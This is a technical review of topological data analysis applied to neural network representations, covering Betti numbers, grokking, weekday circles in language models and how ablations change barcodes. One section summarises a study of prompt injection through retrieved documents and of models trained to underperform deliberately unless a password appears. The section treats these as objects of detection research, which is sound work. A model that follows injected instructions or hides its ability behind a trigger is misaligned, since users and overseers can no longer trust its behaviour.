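They measured distance along the data by counting steps between nearest neighbours. Every step counts as one, however long it is, so stretching a region doesn't by itself increase the measured distances within it. They chose the number of neighbours (14 for the discs and 35 for the other two sets) and the scale so that the Betti numbers of the input were correct, and kept both settings for all later layers. The method therefore gave the right answer for the input by design, but nothing guaranteed that the same settings would suit the hidden layers.

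The extra pieces and holes disappeared quickly, usually leaving each class as a single piece without holes. Networks with ReLU units simplified the data fastest. Networks with tanh units, which map every number smoothly into the range from −1 to 1, were slowest, and the loops of the linked rings lasted longest in them. In shallower networks, most of the simplification happened in the last few layers. Naitzat and colleagues concluded that networks classify data by simplifying its topology.

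The tanh networks are a useful check on this conclusion. A tanh layer with an invertible weight matrix sends different inputs to different outputs and has a continuous inverse, so it can't change any Betti number. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the measured decline to rounding, which merges distinct points when a computer stores values very close to 1 as exactly 1.

The Betti numbers also fell in networks with leaky ReLU, where rounding is a less convincing explanation. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of replacing them with zero, so different inputs still give different outputs, and it has no upper limit near which values could crowd together. In a test on images of the handwritten digit 0, the sum of the Betti numbers fell from 340 after the first layer to 1 after the eighth. All these layers had ten units, and square weight matrices are nearly always invertible,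 so the true topology should hardly have changed. The drop was probably due to changes in geometry.

The digits also show why it matters to be able to tune the settings on a known shape. For the same input images, the Betti numbers summed to 525 at a scale of 1.5, 6 at 2.5 and 1 at 3.5. Nobody knows the true topology of handwritten zeros, so the three results could not be checked against a correct answer to choose the scale.

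### Computing which inputs a network merges

In *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, Beshkov (2025) avoids measuring distances in the hidden layers. A ReLU network divides its input space into convex regions with flat sides, and within each region it acts as a single affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by a shift). Because the map as a whole is continuous, it can change the topology of a closed and bounded set of inputs only by sending different inputs to the same output, which glues them together.

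This can happen in two ways. The affine map may flatten a region into fewer dimensions, or the images of two regions may overlap. Beshkov proves that the overlaps alone determine the homology if the data occupies a convex part of every region. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the regions that contain data points, together with the inequalities Ax ≤ b that define each one.
2. For each data point p in one region, check whether another region contains a point x with the same output. The condition is Φ₂(x) = Φ₁(p) subject to A₂x ≤ b₂, where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the affine maps of the two regions. Linear programming can solve this exactly, up to rounding.
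3. Return to the input data, set the distance between glued points to zero, recompute the shortest paths between all points, and calculate the barcode.

The result is called quotient homology because mathematicians call a space with some of its points glued together a quotient space. The method still uses distances, but it measures them in the input, where the shape is known.

Beshkov first compared the two methods on curves. A small network learned to bend a line segment into a given curve in the plane, and the test used 500 evenly spaced points along the segment. In one example, the two ends of the curve came close without touching. Ordinary persistent homology found a loop, while quotient homology correctly found none. In another, the network mapped separate parts of the segment onto each other, and both methods found two loops.

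Beshkov then repeated Naitzat and colleagues' experiment with 7,500 to 8,000 points per data set. Persistent homology again showed the holes disappearing quickly, but quotient homology showed them disappearing more slowly in all three data sets. Beshkov concludes that the earlier Betti numbers probably reflected geometric changes, and that the topology changes much more gradually.

The calculation may exaggerate the difference between the methods, because it examines only regions that contain at least one data point and skips pairs of regions that are far apart. Every overlap it misses makes a hole seem to survive longer. It may also err in the opposite direction, because the matching point x may lie in a part of the region where no real data could occur. Beshkov discusses both errors but can't say how large they are in practice. The slower decline is still plausible, since it is what one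 would expect from the leaky ReLU networks.

The two methods also measure different things. Suppose a layer squeezes nine discs to within a millionth of a unit of one another. Quotient homology still counts nine pieces because no two points have merged, whereas persistent homology counts one at any ordinary scale. Nine is the correct topological count, but one may better describe what later layers can use, because they would have to magnify the differences enormously to separate the discs. Similarly, a hole may vanish from the barcode after an ablation even though the ablation merged no two hidden states.

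Quotient homology can't yet resolve this for language models. Beshkov considers it to require too much computation to be practical for large networks, and it works only on networks made of affine pieces, which rules out the attention used in transformers.

### Modular addition

Modular addition works like a clock, with the count starting again from zero when it reaches n. With n = 59, for example, 40 + 30 = 11. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on this task and derived the shapes that should appear inside them.

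Each input is a pair of numbers (a, b), and each number runs around a cycle. If the network keeps both numbers, its representations of the pairs form a torus. The answer depends only on a + b, so a circle is enough at the output. Between the input and the output, the shape depends on how the network combines the two numbers.

Networks trained on this task place the numbers around circles. Let θ_a = 2πfa/n be the angle for the number a, where the frequency f says how many times the representation goes round the circle as a runs through all its values. Earlier work had shown that the input to a first-layer unit's activation function is approximately

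N(a, b) = cos(θ_a + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R)

where the phases φ_L and φ_R are fixed for each unit. If the two phases are equal, with common value φ, the formula becomes

N(a, b) = (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ

Every unit with this frequency then depends on the same two quantities, cos θ_a + cos θ_b and sin θ_a + sin θ_b. These are the coordinates of the sum of two arrows of length 1, and such sums fill a disc of radius 2. If the phases vary independently from unit to unit, the units together preserve cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b, which describe a torus.

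| Condition | Expected shape | β0 | β1 | β2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal phases, first layer | Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent phases, first layer | Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Output | Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The disc still contains the answer. The sum of the two arrows points along the angle (θ_a + θ_b)/2, or in the opposite direction, and has length 2|cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)|. Its direction therefore depends on the sum of the two numbers, and its length depends on their difference. The output also depends on the difference, so its points form a ring with some thickness instead of a thin circle, but both shapes have the same Betti numbers.

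The researchers compared four designs. One adds the vectors for a and b and passes the result to a feed-forward network. Another places the two vectors end to end, which keeps them separate. The other two are transformers, one with learned attention and one whose attention always weights both numbers equally. Zhong and colleagues had argued in 2023 that these two transformers use different algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza. In the Clock, the attention layer already produces a circle of answers, while in the Pizza it produces the disc.

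Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained each design 100 times with one, two and three layers. For each network, they grouped the units by frequency and analysed each group separately. Every cloud contained all 59² = 3,481 pairs.

In the first layer, both transformers and the network that adds the vectors mostly produced discs, while the network that keeps the vectors separate produced a torus. In later layers, the first three networks produced either a disc or a circle, and the fourth went directly from the torus to a circle. The two transformers gave nearly identical results, which is evidence against the claim that they use different algorithms. A separate principal component analysis was consistent with these shapes. Two components accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in the examples that formed discs, while four components each accounted for about 25 per cent in the torus.

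Persistent homology made one kind of mistake. In some networks it found a disc at the output, where the theory predicts a ring. The researchers checked several of these cases by hand and each time found a ring whose hole was too small for the method to detect.

The discs in the first layer of the transformers are also approximate. The learned phases were nearly equal, but even a small difference between phases is generally enough to preserve all four quantities, so the exact shape is a torus squashed almost flat. The barcode shows a disc at any scale larger than the remaining thickness. A disc is a reasonable description of the cloud, but two networks that both form tori may have different measured Betti numbers because one torus is flatter than the other.

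### A loop that appears during training

A small network learning modular addition often memorises the training examples first and gives correct answers to new ones only much later. This sudden shift to generalising is called grokking. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a loop appears in the representation at the same time.

They trained transformers and feed-forward networks on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197, using 20 to 30 per cent of all pairs for training. The main cloud was the embeddings of the individual numbers, so it had 197 points for modulo 197. In the transformer, the longest H1 lifetime stayed at about 0.08 while the network memorised, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as it began to generalise. In the feed-forward network, it rose from 0.08 to about 0.29–0.35. With less training data, both generalisation and the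 loop came later. The transformer generalised after 15,000 to 20,000 steps with 30 per cent of the pairs, and after 35,000 to 45,000 with 20 per cent.

A loop could also grow simply because training continues. To test this, Tang and colleagues randomly permuted a share of the training labels, so that a network could still memorise the examples but the rule would be harder to learn. With up to 10 per cent of the labels permuted, the transformer still generalised and the loop still appeared. With 20 per cent or more, it failed to generalise within 60,000 steps, and both the loop and its correlation with test accuracy were largely absent. The missing loop is stronger evidence than the missing correlation, because test accuracy that barely changes will correlate weakly with anything else.

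In the feed-forward network, the correlation between the longest lifetime and test accuracy persisted with more of the labels permuted. In the deeper layers, it was 0.62 with 20 per cent of the labels permuted, remained above 0.5 with half permuted, and disappeared only when all were permuted.

A further control used networks trained on handwritten digits, a task with no obvious cycle. The longest lifetime rose gradually, and no single loop stood out. This makes it less likely that generalisation alone causes the jump seen in modular addition.

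In the transformer, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the topology did. The networks were saved every 500 steps, so the gap is only two measurements, but it was consistent across the runs that generalised. Tang and colleagues suggest that the transformer finds a working solution first and then tidies its representation. The loop, at least in the form that persistent homology can detect, is therefore unlikely to be what first makes generalisation possible. In the feed-forward network, the two changes happened at about the same time.

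These results show that a loop becomes more prominent, which is a weaker result than recovering the exact Betti numbers. The embeddings use several frequencies at once, and each frequency arranges the numbers around its own circle in a different order. With three frequencies of equal strength, the 197 points would be scattered over the product of three circles. If each circle had a radius of 1, neighbouring points would be roughly 1.1 apart, compared with 0.03 on a single circle, so the loops would be hard to detect. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues avoided this by separating the frequencies before computing the barcode.

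### Rotating objects

In *LocaLeJEPA*, Tandon, Borgi and colleagues (2026) tested image encoders, networks that convert a picture into a vector, on photographs of real objects. The paper is mainly about LocaLeReg, a training method that keeps an encoder from giving all images nearly the same vector. LocaLeReg spreads the vectors out within local groups, whereas an existing method, SIGReg, pushes the full set of vectors towards a bell-shaped distribution.

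The test uses COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, with 72 views of each object at intervals of 5 degrees. The last view is next to the first, so the views should form a closed loop. During training, the researchers varied the images only in colour and sharpness, so they didn't explicitly teach the encoders to ignore rotation. For each object, they divided all distances by the median distance between its views, which makes the lifetimes comparable between pixels and encoder outputs.

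| Representation | Median longest H1 lifetime |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.387 |
| LocaLeReg encoder, end of training | 0.190 ± 0.005 |
| SIGReg encoder, end of training | 0.175 ± 0.002 |
| 72 evenly spaced points on a perfect circle (calculated) | 1.16 |

The encoder values are averages over three training runs. The median never exceeded 0.196 across both methods and all tested versions of the encoders. The loop was already much less prominent in the pixels than in a perfect circle, and encoding roughly halved its lifetime again.

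The lifetimes may be short for several reasons. The encoder may bring opposite views close together, or the views may follow a closed curve that winds through so many dimensions that the views are all almost equally far apart. Some objects also look much the same from every side, so their views barely form a loop. The lifetimes alone don't show which of these explanations apply, and without a null model it is unclear whether a lifetime of 0.19 is longer than that of an accidental loop. The difference between the training methods is also small. LocaLeReg did better in all three runs at the end of training, but in only two of three when the researchers compared the versions that recognised the objects best.

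In a related test, two figurines rotated independently, so their views should form a torus. The researchers trained a small additional model to read the two angles from the encoder's output. In one comparison, the average error was 2.68 degrees with LocaLeReg and 3.28 degrees with SIGReg, although neither encoder was trained on these images. The outputs therefore contain accurate information about both angles. But the researchers didn't compute Betti numbers, and a model like this can recover the angles even when the torus is too distorted to appear in a barcode, so this doesn't test persistent homology.

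### When recovery succeeded

The method succeeded most clearly on modular addition, where it distinguished a disc from a torus in networks trained from many starting points. The researchers could use every possible input, so the sample had no accidental gaps. If each circle of the torus has a radius of 1, neighbouring points are only 0.11 apart, while the loops should last until a scale of about 1.7.

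Dense sampling wasn't sufficient, though. The turntable photographs cover the circle even more densely, with 72 views instead of 59 values, but still gave only short bars. Neighbouring points can be far apart in the representation even when the underlying variable changes in small steps. For example, turning an object by 5 degrees can change many pixels.

Low noise was the other important factor. In modular addition, only a and b varied, and grouping the units by frequency removed most of what would have obscured the shape. The researchers could do this because they knew the latent variables, the hidden quantities that determine where each point should lie. The same knowledge helped them recognise the false discs at the output as errors, and without the theory they might have concluded that these networks had no ring.

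Knowing the shape of the input was less helpful. Naitzat and colleagues tuned their settings until the method recovered that shape, but the same settings probably did not distinguish geometric from topological changes in the hidden layers.

Conditions are rarely this favourable in language models. The days of the week have only seven values, and ordinary text adds unrelated variation. Even when a concept suggests a circle, usually no formula predicts the shape of its representation at a particular layer.

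## What shapes have been found in large language models?

Researchers have measured the shape of single concepts, such as the days of the week, and of mixed clouds, such as the hidden states of thousands of prompts. Studies of single concepts have found loops with a recognisable meaning, but by looking at plots rather than computing barcodes. Studies of mixed clouds have computed barcodes and found clear differences between models or between types of input, but they haven't identified what any of the loops represents.

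### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues searched the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders for multi-dimensional features, without choosing the concepts in advance. Suppose a model's hidden states contain a circle. Two dictionary directions are enough to span its plane, but both coefficients would have to be active for almost every point, and training penalises active coefficients. The autoencoder is more likely to learn many directions spread around the plane, each active only for nearby points. Neighbouring directions have a high cosine similarity, so grouping directions by similarity should collect the whole circle.

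The search has three steps:

1. Group the dictionary directions by cosine similarity.
2. Pass hidden states through the autoencoder and set every coefficient outside one group to zero. Drop the states for which the whole group is inactive.
3. Plot the resulting partial reconstructions along their principal components and look for a shape.

The second step ablates the reconstruction, not the model, because the network never runs on the result. It also removes much of what the surrounding text contributes to a hidden state, which probably helps explain why the circles look so tidy.

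| | GPT-2 small | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 7 | 8 |
| Dictionary directions | about 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Groups | 1,000 | about 2,700 |
| Groups inspected by eye | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Circles found | weekdays, months, years of the 20th century | weekdays, months |

A century doesn't return to its starting point, so there is no obvious reason for the representation of 1999 to lie next to that of 1900. The years may instead follow an open curve that bends most of the way round, which is hard to tell from a closed loop in a plot. In Mistral 7B, related words also fell in sensible places on the circles of days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

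The circles appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures intensity, and the circle's radius changes along it, so Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the full shape as a cone. A loop around a cone can slide to the tip and shrink to a point, so a cone that includes its tip has no hole. The Euclidean barcode of the full cloud would therefore contain a long H1 bar only if few points lay near the tip. Cosine distance should restore the loop. The cone's tip is at the origin, where all the group's coefficients are zero, so ignoring the lengths of the vectors turns the cone back into a ring.

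Engels and colleagues also scored the groups automatically. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that don't occur together. For a two-dimensional cloud f, they calculated

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information between two perpendicular coordinates a and b, and the minimum runs over all rotations. They also calculated the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band across the cloud. A genuinely two-dimensional feature should have a high S and a small share of points in any such band. The weekday group ranked 9th of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2, and the other two circles ranked 15th and 28th. This test doesn't look for holes, however. The coordinates of a uniformly filled disc aren't independent either, so a high score doesn't imply a loop.

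The weekday plane affects Mistral 7B's output, so it isn't just a product of the autoencoder. Engels and colleagues moved the hidden state to another day within this plane and measured how far the model's preference shifted from the original answer towards the new one. At layer 8, the shift was 2.01 logits (a logit is the model's raw score for a token), compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the weekday questions. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave a shift of 2.32 logits and the fitted one had almost no effect.

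A model can also have the circles without being able to calculate with them. GPT-2 correctly answered 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions, about as many as it would by guessing a day or month at random. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125 of those questions, respectively. The circles in GPT-2 must therefore come from something other than successful calendar arithmetic.

### Inside the weekday circle

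Gupta and colleagues tested whether hours of the day fill the gaps between the days by combining 22 clock times with the seven days in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}". In Llama-3.1-8B, the representations varied with clock time along one direction and with weekday in a plane almost perpendicular to it. They therefore look more like seven strands running along a cylinder than a ring with hours between the days.

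Another test used sentences that were uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". As the two days became equally likely, the hidden states moved inwards along the spoke of one day instead of round the circle towards the other. At an even split, they were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the day was certain. The points therefore form a star with an open middle. If greater uncertainty moved them all the way to the centre, the loop would disappear even though the seven days kept their positions.

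Later layers respond little to changes near each day, and these seven regions of low sensitivity also extend outwards beyond the circle. Earlier work had associated low sensitivity with states that a model normally produces, so the stronger response between the days is evidence that the model doesn't normally produce the states there. Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL showed the same pattern, though in GPT-2 XL it was clearest for changes along the circle. Part of the pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday words. When Gupta and colleagues excluded these scores, the pattern weakened but remained. They caution that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal states.

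The position of "weekend" in Mistral 7B doesn't contradict this, because it may be an eighth separate state. Gupta and colleagues searched web text only for hidden states at the names of the seven days.

### An automated search that failed

Inspecting thousands of plots is slow, and a two-dimensional plot can miss a shape that needs more dimensions. The failed search for the weekday circle in *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* was an attempt to replace the inspection with a ring score, a number that is high when a cloud has one dominant loop. Let the H1 bars have lifetimes p₀ ≥ p₁ ≥ p₂ and so on. The score compares p₀, the candidate loop, with the remaining lifetimes, which represent competing loops. It comes in two versions:

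- The diameter score uses lifetimes d − b and divides by a quantity proportional to the cloud's diameter.
- The ratio score uses the ratios d / b instead and divides by the largest of them.

Each group of autoencoder directions in GPT-2 small received both scores and a p-value based on how it scored relative to the other groups.

Many groups had p-values below 0.05, but this is weak evidence, because if groups are ranked against one another, about one in twenty will fall below 0.05 even if none contains a ring. A proper null model would use clouds that are known to have no ring but otherwise resemble the real ones. The group of fragments from the beginnings of texts passed on both scores, although its plots showed three fairly long bars and several small loops. Another group, which passed on the ratio score, included a feature for the comma in dates such as "Sent: Tuesday, April 03", which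 is close to the weekdays, although the points were commas.

The two scores also disagreed on three groups from a second grouping method, which had a ratio score of exactly 2, among the highest of all, but a diameter score of 0.0000. A loop can have a high death-to-birth ratio and still be negligible in size compared with the cloud, so the ratio score is unreliable for clouds with very tight clusters.

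The author's suspicion of the token sample has some support, since the same tokens were often the strongest examples for many different features. Choosing tokens that activate a group often and strongly might have given cleaner point clouds. The ready-made autoencoder is a less convincing explanation, because Engels and colleagues also used a public set for GPT-2 and trained their own only for Mistral 7B.

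The search never found a group containing the weekday names, so it did not test whether persistent homology can detect their circle. Even with such a group, the cone could have been a problem, because the method keeps the first 20 principal components, which include the intensity direction. The author also notes that the ring scores are designed to detect a single prominent loop and would give a lower score to a torus, which has two.

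### Manifolds split across many directions

The grouping step may be at fault as well. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how a dictionary of straight directions can represent a curved shape. In the ideal case, a small fixed group S of directions reconstructs every point x of the manifold to within an error ε:

‖x − Σ z_i(x) D_i‖ ≤ ε, with the sum over the directions i in S

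Here D_i is a dictionary direction and z_i(x) its coefficient. The group works like a set of coordinate axes, and the coefficients change smoothly as x moves along the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this compact capture. They prove that an idealised autoencoder achieves it for a manifold in k dimensions if k of its directions span the right subspace, the reconstruction error is small, and the cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1). For a flat circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so all directions would have to be at least about 70 degrees apart. Directions crowded around a circle, as Engels and colleagues expected, don't meet this condition, but compact capture could still occur without it.

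Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 directions on artificial data that mixed known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Compact capture worked best when about four coefficients could be active at once. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, so that unrelated directions covered separate pieces. Allowing more made many redundant directions active for each point, some responding to small regions and others to large ones, which they call dilution. Goodfire, the company where much of this work took place, also reports dilution in autoencoders trained on real models.

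Dilution makes it hard to find manifolds by looking for similar directions. Suppose seven directions point to the days of the week, evenly spaced around a flat circle. Neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but days three steps apart have −0.90, so they look unrelated or even opposed. A method that links similar directions into chains can still collect all seven if its threshold is below 0.62. Engels and colleagues used 0.5 for Mistral 7B. When they varied the threshold, they found the weekday group only in a middle range. Low thresholds merged all features into one group, and high thresholds left each feature on its own.

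Bhalla and colleagues therefore group directions by when they are active. They record for each hidden state whether direction i is on (s_i = 1) or off, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. In its usual form, the probability of a pattern is

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ h_i s_i + Σ J_ij s_i s_j)

where h_i reflects how often direction i is active and J_ij how strongly directions i and j depend on each other. A large positive J_ij means that the two tend to be active together, as in compact capture. A large negative one means that they tend to exclude each other, as directions for different parts of a shattered circle would. Both are signs that the directions belong to the same manifold. On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds, and decoding each group reproduced its shape. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found both manifolds that the researchers already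 knew from labelled examples and new ones.

Bhalla and colleagues' labelled examples include ages, temperatures and colours as well as weekdays. The colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, where hue varies around the bowl and lightness is another dimension. If colours also fill the bottom of the bowl, the surface has the topology of a disc, so a concept can vary in a cycle without leaving a hole in the point cloud. Bhalla and colleagues also moved hidden states between the average positions of two values and found that the model's predictions changed smoothly. This is weaker evidence for a continuous manifold than it seems, because the smoothness can depend on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues moved between weekdays, the output changed smoothly at layer 28 but in steps at layer 2, before most of the network's processing.

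### The tokens of a single sentence

The cloud can also consist of all the tokens in one sentence, with one point per token. Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, computed a barcode for each such cloud and summarised it in a number they call perforation:

φ = β1 log 2 + β2 log 3 + β3 log 5 + …

The weights are the logarithms of the prime numbers. A circle has a perforation of 0.69, a sphere 1.10 and a torus 2.48. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the Betti numbers can be recovered from the perforation. For the torus, e^2.48 is 12 = 2² × 3, which means two loops and one cavity. β0 isn't part of the sum, so one cluster and seven clusters both have a perforation of zero. A barcode also has different Betti numbers at different scales, so perforation depends on which bars one counts.

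Fitz and colleagues first trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence token by token and carry a memory vector along. They sampled 2,000 sentences at each stage of training. In English, German and Japanese, the perforation of the hidden states rose from near zero to the mid-teens within about 20 passes through the training text, while that of the input embeddings fell from the mid-teens to near zero. As a control, they trained networks on random sequences of the same words. The perforation of the hidden states did not rise in these networks, even when the words had their natural frequencies. The holes therefore depend on the order of words in real sentences.

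By contrast, in the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open transformers saved at different stages of training, perforation dropped sharply at first and then stayed below about 2 in all six layers. A 160-million-parameter version also lost its holes on random text, so perforation didn't distinguish natural language from random words in transformers. Fitz and colleagues suspected that the dense connections between tokens in a transformer caused the low perforation. To test this, they trained a convolutional network, whose layers each connect only nearby tokens. Its middle layers settled at a perforation of 3 to 6, between the other two designs.

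This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because Pythia also differed from the other networks in its training data and vocabulary. The tested transformers were also very small by current standards. The individual loops have not been identified. If there were no higher-dimensional holes, a perforation of 15 would correspond to about 22 loops. That is a large number for one sentence, so many of them are probably small and short-lived.

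The low perforation of transformers is also compatible with a weekday circle, because perforation is measured within single sentences and hardly any sentence names all seven days. The circle appears only when one compares hidden states from many sentences, so an ablation could destroy it without changing the perforation of any single sentence.

In *TGO-IV*, Kapil and Upla (2026) applied a similar method to a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats each as a token. Using their Transformer Geometry Observatory, they followed one image through 12 layers at six points during training. Each cloud had 197 points in 384 dimensions, which they consider too sparse to reconstruct a manifold faithfully. The barcodes of neighbouring layers became more alike as training progressed, although relatively large differences remained around layers 3, 10 and 12. They compared barcodes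 using the bottleneck distance, the largest shift needed to match one barcode to another. This distance also falls if the whole cloud shrinks, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that the topology became more stable.

Betti curves for such clouds start with β0 at 197, the number of tokens, whatever the network has learned. A curve dominated by β0 at small scales is therefore a consequence of the method and isn't evidence of clusters. The result is also about images, so it doesn't show what happens in a language model.

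### How adversarial inputs change the barcode

The largest study of mixed clouds, *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025), is about security. It compared ordinary prompts with prompts in which a retrieved document contained hidden instructions, using the hidden state of each prompt's last token in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer and type of prompt, the team drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 points, computed barcodes for H0 and H1, and reduced each barcode to the same kind of 41-number summary that Malhotra and colleagues later used for fine-tuning.

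Adversarial prompts gave clouds with larger gaps between points and with fewer loops, which formed later but lasted longer.

| Quantity | Change with adversarial prompts | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean death in H0 | higher | none |
| Number of H1 bars | lower | reversed in the last layer of Phi3-mini; no consistent direction in Llama 3 70B |
| Mean lifetime in H1 | higher | reversed in the last layer of Mixtral |

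Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression. The name is a little confusing, since the points are further apart. Simply enlarging a cloud would raise the mean death in H0 and the lifetimes in H1, so those two changes might reflect only size. But it wouldn't change the number of loops, so the smaller number of H1 bars in most of the models is better evidence of a change in shape.

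They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to perform badly on certain questions unless the prompt contained a password. They found the same pattern when they compared the hidden states with and without the password, so it is not specific to one kind of attack.

A simple classifier using the barcode summaries distinguished ordinary from adversarial clouds with 100 per cent accuracy in every model. High accuracy is easier to reach here because each barcode describes 4,096 prompts of the same type, and averages over so many prompts vary little. A linear classifier using single hidden states from Mistral 7B reached 99.5 per cent at layer 1 and 100 per cent at the other four layers tested. The subsamples must also overlap heavily, because the full data set has only about 62,000 prompts. Each prompt would appear in about eight subsamples per layer, so the test data would not be independent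 of the training data. Fay and colleagues present the barcodes mainly as a way to describe how the two clouds differ, which a linear classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal, rather than as a detector.

One control used the local dispersion ratio, which is the variance of a point's nearest neighbours in all secondary directions divided by their variance in the main one. Two random sets of ordinary prompts had almost the same ratio as each other, as did two sets of adversarial prompts, so the difference between the two types is unlikely to be sampling noise. The ratio also depended on the model's response. In the middle layers, adversarial prompts had a higher ratio than ordinary prompts when the model followed or ignored the hidden instructions, whereas prompts that the model refused fell into a more compact region.

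Another analysis used the network's units as points, plotting each unit's value in one layer against its value in the next for a single prompt. In Mistral 7B, the loops in these plots were more prominent for ordinary prompts in early layers and for adversarial prompts in later ones, with the two kinds of prompt diverging strongly from around layer 12. Randomly permuting the units removed this difference, so the difference depends on how units are matched between layers. The loops describe the scatter plot of units rather than the arrangement of prompts. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would change them, but would not change the barcode of a cloud of hidden states.

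Fay and colleagues don't try to interpret the loops. Their barcodes show that adversarial prompts change the cloud in a similar way across most of the tested models, but the barcodes don't identify a concept whose loop has appeared or disappeared. If an ablation produced the same change, it would be just as unclear which concept it had affected.

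## What can an ablation do to a shape, mathematically?

Some effects of an ablation on a barcode follow from geometry alone, so we can work them out before running a model. Even at the ablated site, removing a direction can create a loop, and removing the entire plane containing a circle can still leave a loop.

### How distances change

Take two hidden states x_i and x_j at distance d. Their difference has a part along the ablated direction v and a part perpendicular to it, and directional ablation deletes the part along v. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new distance d′ satisfies

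d′² = d² − ((x_i − x_j)·v)²

For a subspace spanned by perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of V, the formula becomes d′² = d² − ‖Vᵀ(x_i − x_j)‖². Zero and mean ablation differ by a constant shift, which cancels in x_i − x_j, so these formulas apply to both.

The ablation cannot increase the distance between any two points, so every edge of the Vietoris–Rips complex at a given scale remains, and new ones may appear. Connected pieces therefore merge at the same scale or a smaller one. For example, if sentences in two languages form two clusters that differ only along v, the long H0 bar that corresponded to the gap between them shrinks to the ordinary spacing between points.

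After an ablation, existing loops can vanish, survive or move to other scales, and new ones can appear, because a new edge may close a loop and new triangles may fill one.

The size of the effect depends on the direction. Ablating a random direction in D dimensions removes, on average, 1/D of each squared distance. With 2,048 dimensions this is about 0.05 per cent, which would hardly show in a barcode. Srivastav used random vectors as controls because in that many dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to the language direction. But ablating a targeted direction can remove the whole distance between two points.

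*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) compares how targeted and random ablations affect the predictions of a language model that tracks how many characters a line of text already contains. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states for each character count and zero-ablated the top k principal components of these averages. For comparison, they removed a random k-dimensional subspace. Removing the character-count subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. The researchers caution that, in general, a subspace found this way may also carry other features, although they considered this less likely for the character count because it is active nearly all the time. If other features share the subspace, the ablation also removes the distances those features contribute.

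Distances are certain to shrink only when the ablation is a projection. Zero-ablating an attention head subtracts the head's output o_i from each state, which gives

d′ = ‖(x_i − x_j) − (o_i − o_j)‖

Ablating the head increases the distance between two states if its output had brought them closer together, and a single cluster may split in two. Resampling can also increase distances, because it gives each state a component from another input. Setting one coefficient of a sparse autoencoder to zero can do the same, because the amount this subtracts may differ from the state's actual component along the dictionary direction.

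### A limit on the change in the barcode

Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, prove a general limit on how far a barcode can move. Pair each hidden state with its ablated version, and let δ be the largest change in any pairwise distance:

δ = max |d_ij − d′_ij|

The bottleneck distance between the two persistence diagrams is then at most δ. Chazal and colleagues state this bound in terms of the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which is half the smallest δ that any way of pairing the points gives, and they note that the bound is tight. The bound is δ when the scale is the length of the longest allowed edge, and δ/2 when the scale is half that length, as in the convention of Naitzat and colleagues.

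For directional ablation, δ can't exceed the spread of the cloud along v, meaning the largest value of |(x_i − x_j)·v|. It is often much smaller. If two points are d apart and differ by c along v, their distance falls by

d − √(d² − c²)

which is about c²/(2d) when c is small. Suppose the seven weekday points form a flat circle of radius 1 and also differ by at most 0.2 in a third dimension. Neighbouring days are at least 0.868 apart, so removing the third dimension changes no distance by more than 0.023. The loop then has to survive, because its lifetime is about 1.1, and the best matching can discard a bar only at a cost of half its lifetime. More generally, any bar longer than 2δ must have a counterpart after the ablation.

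A large δ doesn't imply a large change. One outlier far from a ring can make δ large even if the ablation leaves the ring unchanged.

The limit is different for Čech complexes, which fill in a group of points when balls of a chosen radius around them share a common point. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) gives the limit as the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point in either cloud to the nearest point in the other. Zero ablation moves a hidden state h by |h·v|, which can be large because all states share an offset along v. The barcode doesn't depend on this offset, so the mean-centred version gives a more useful limit.

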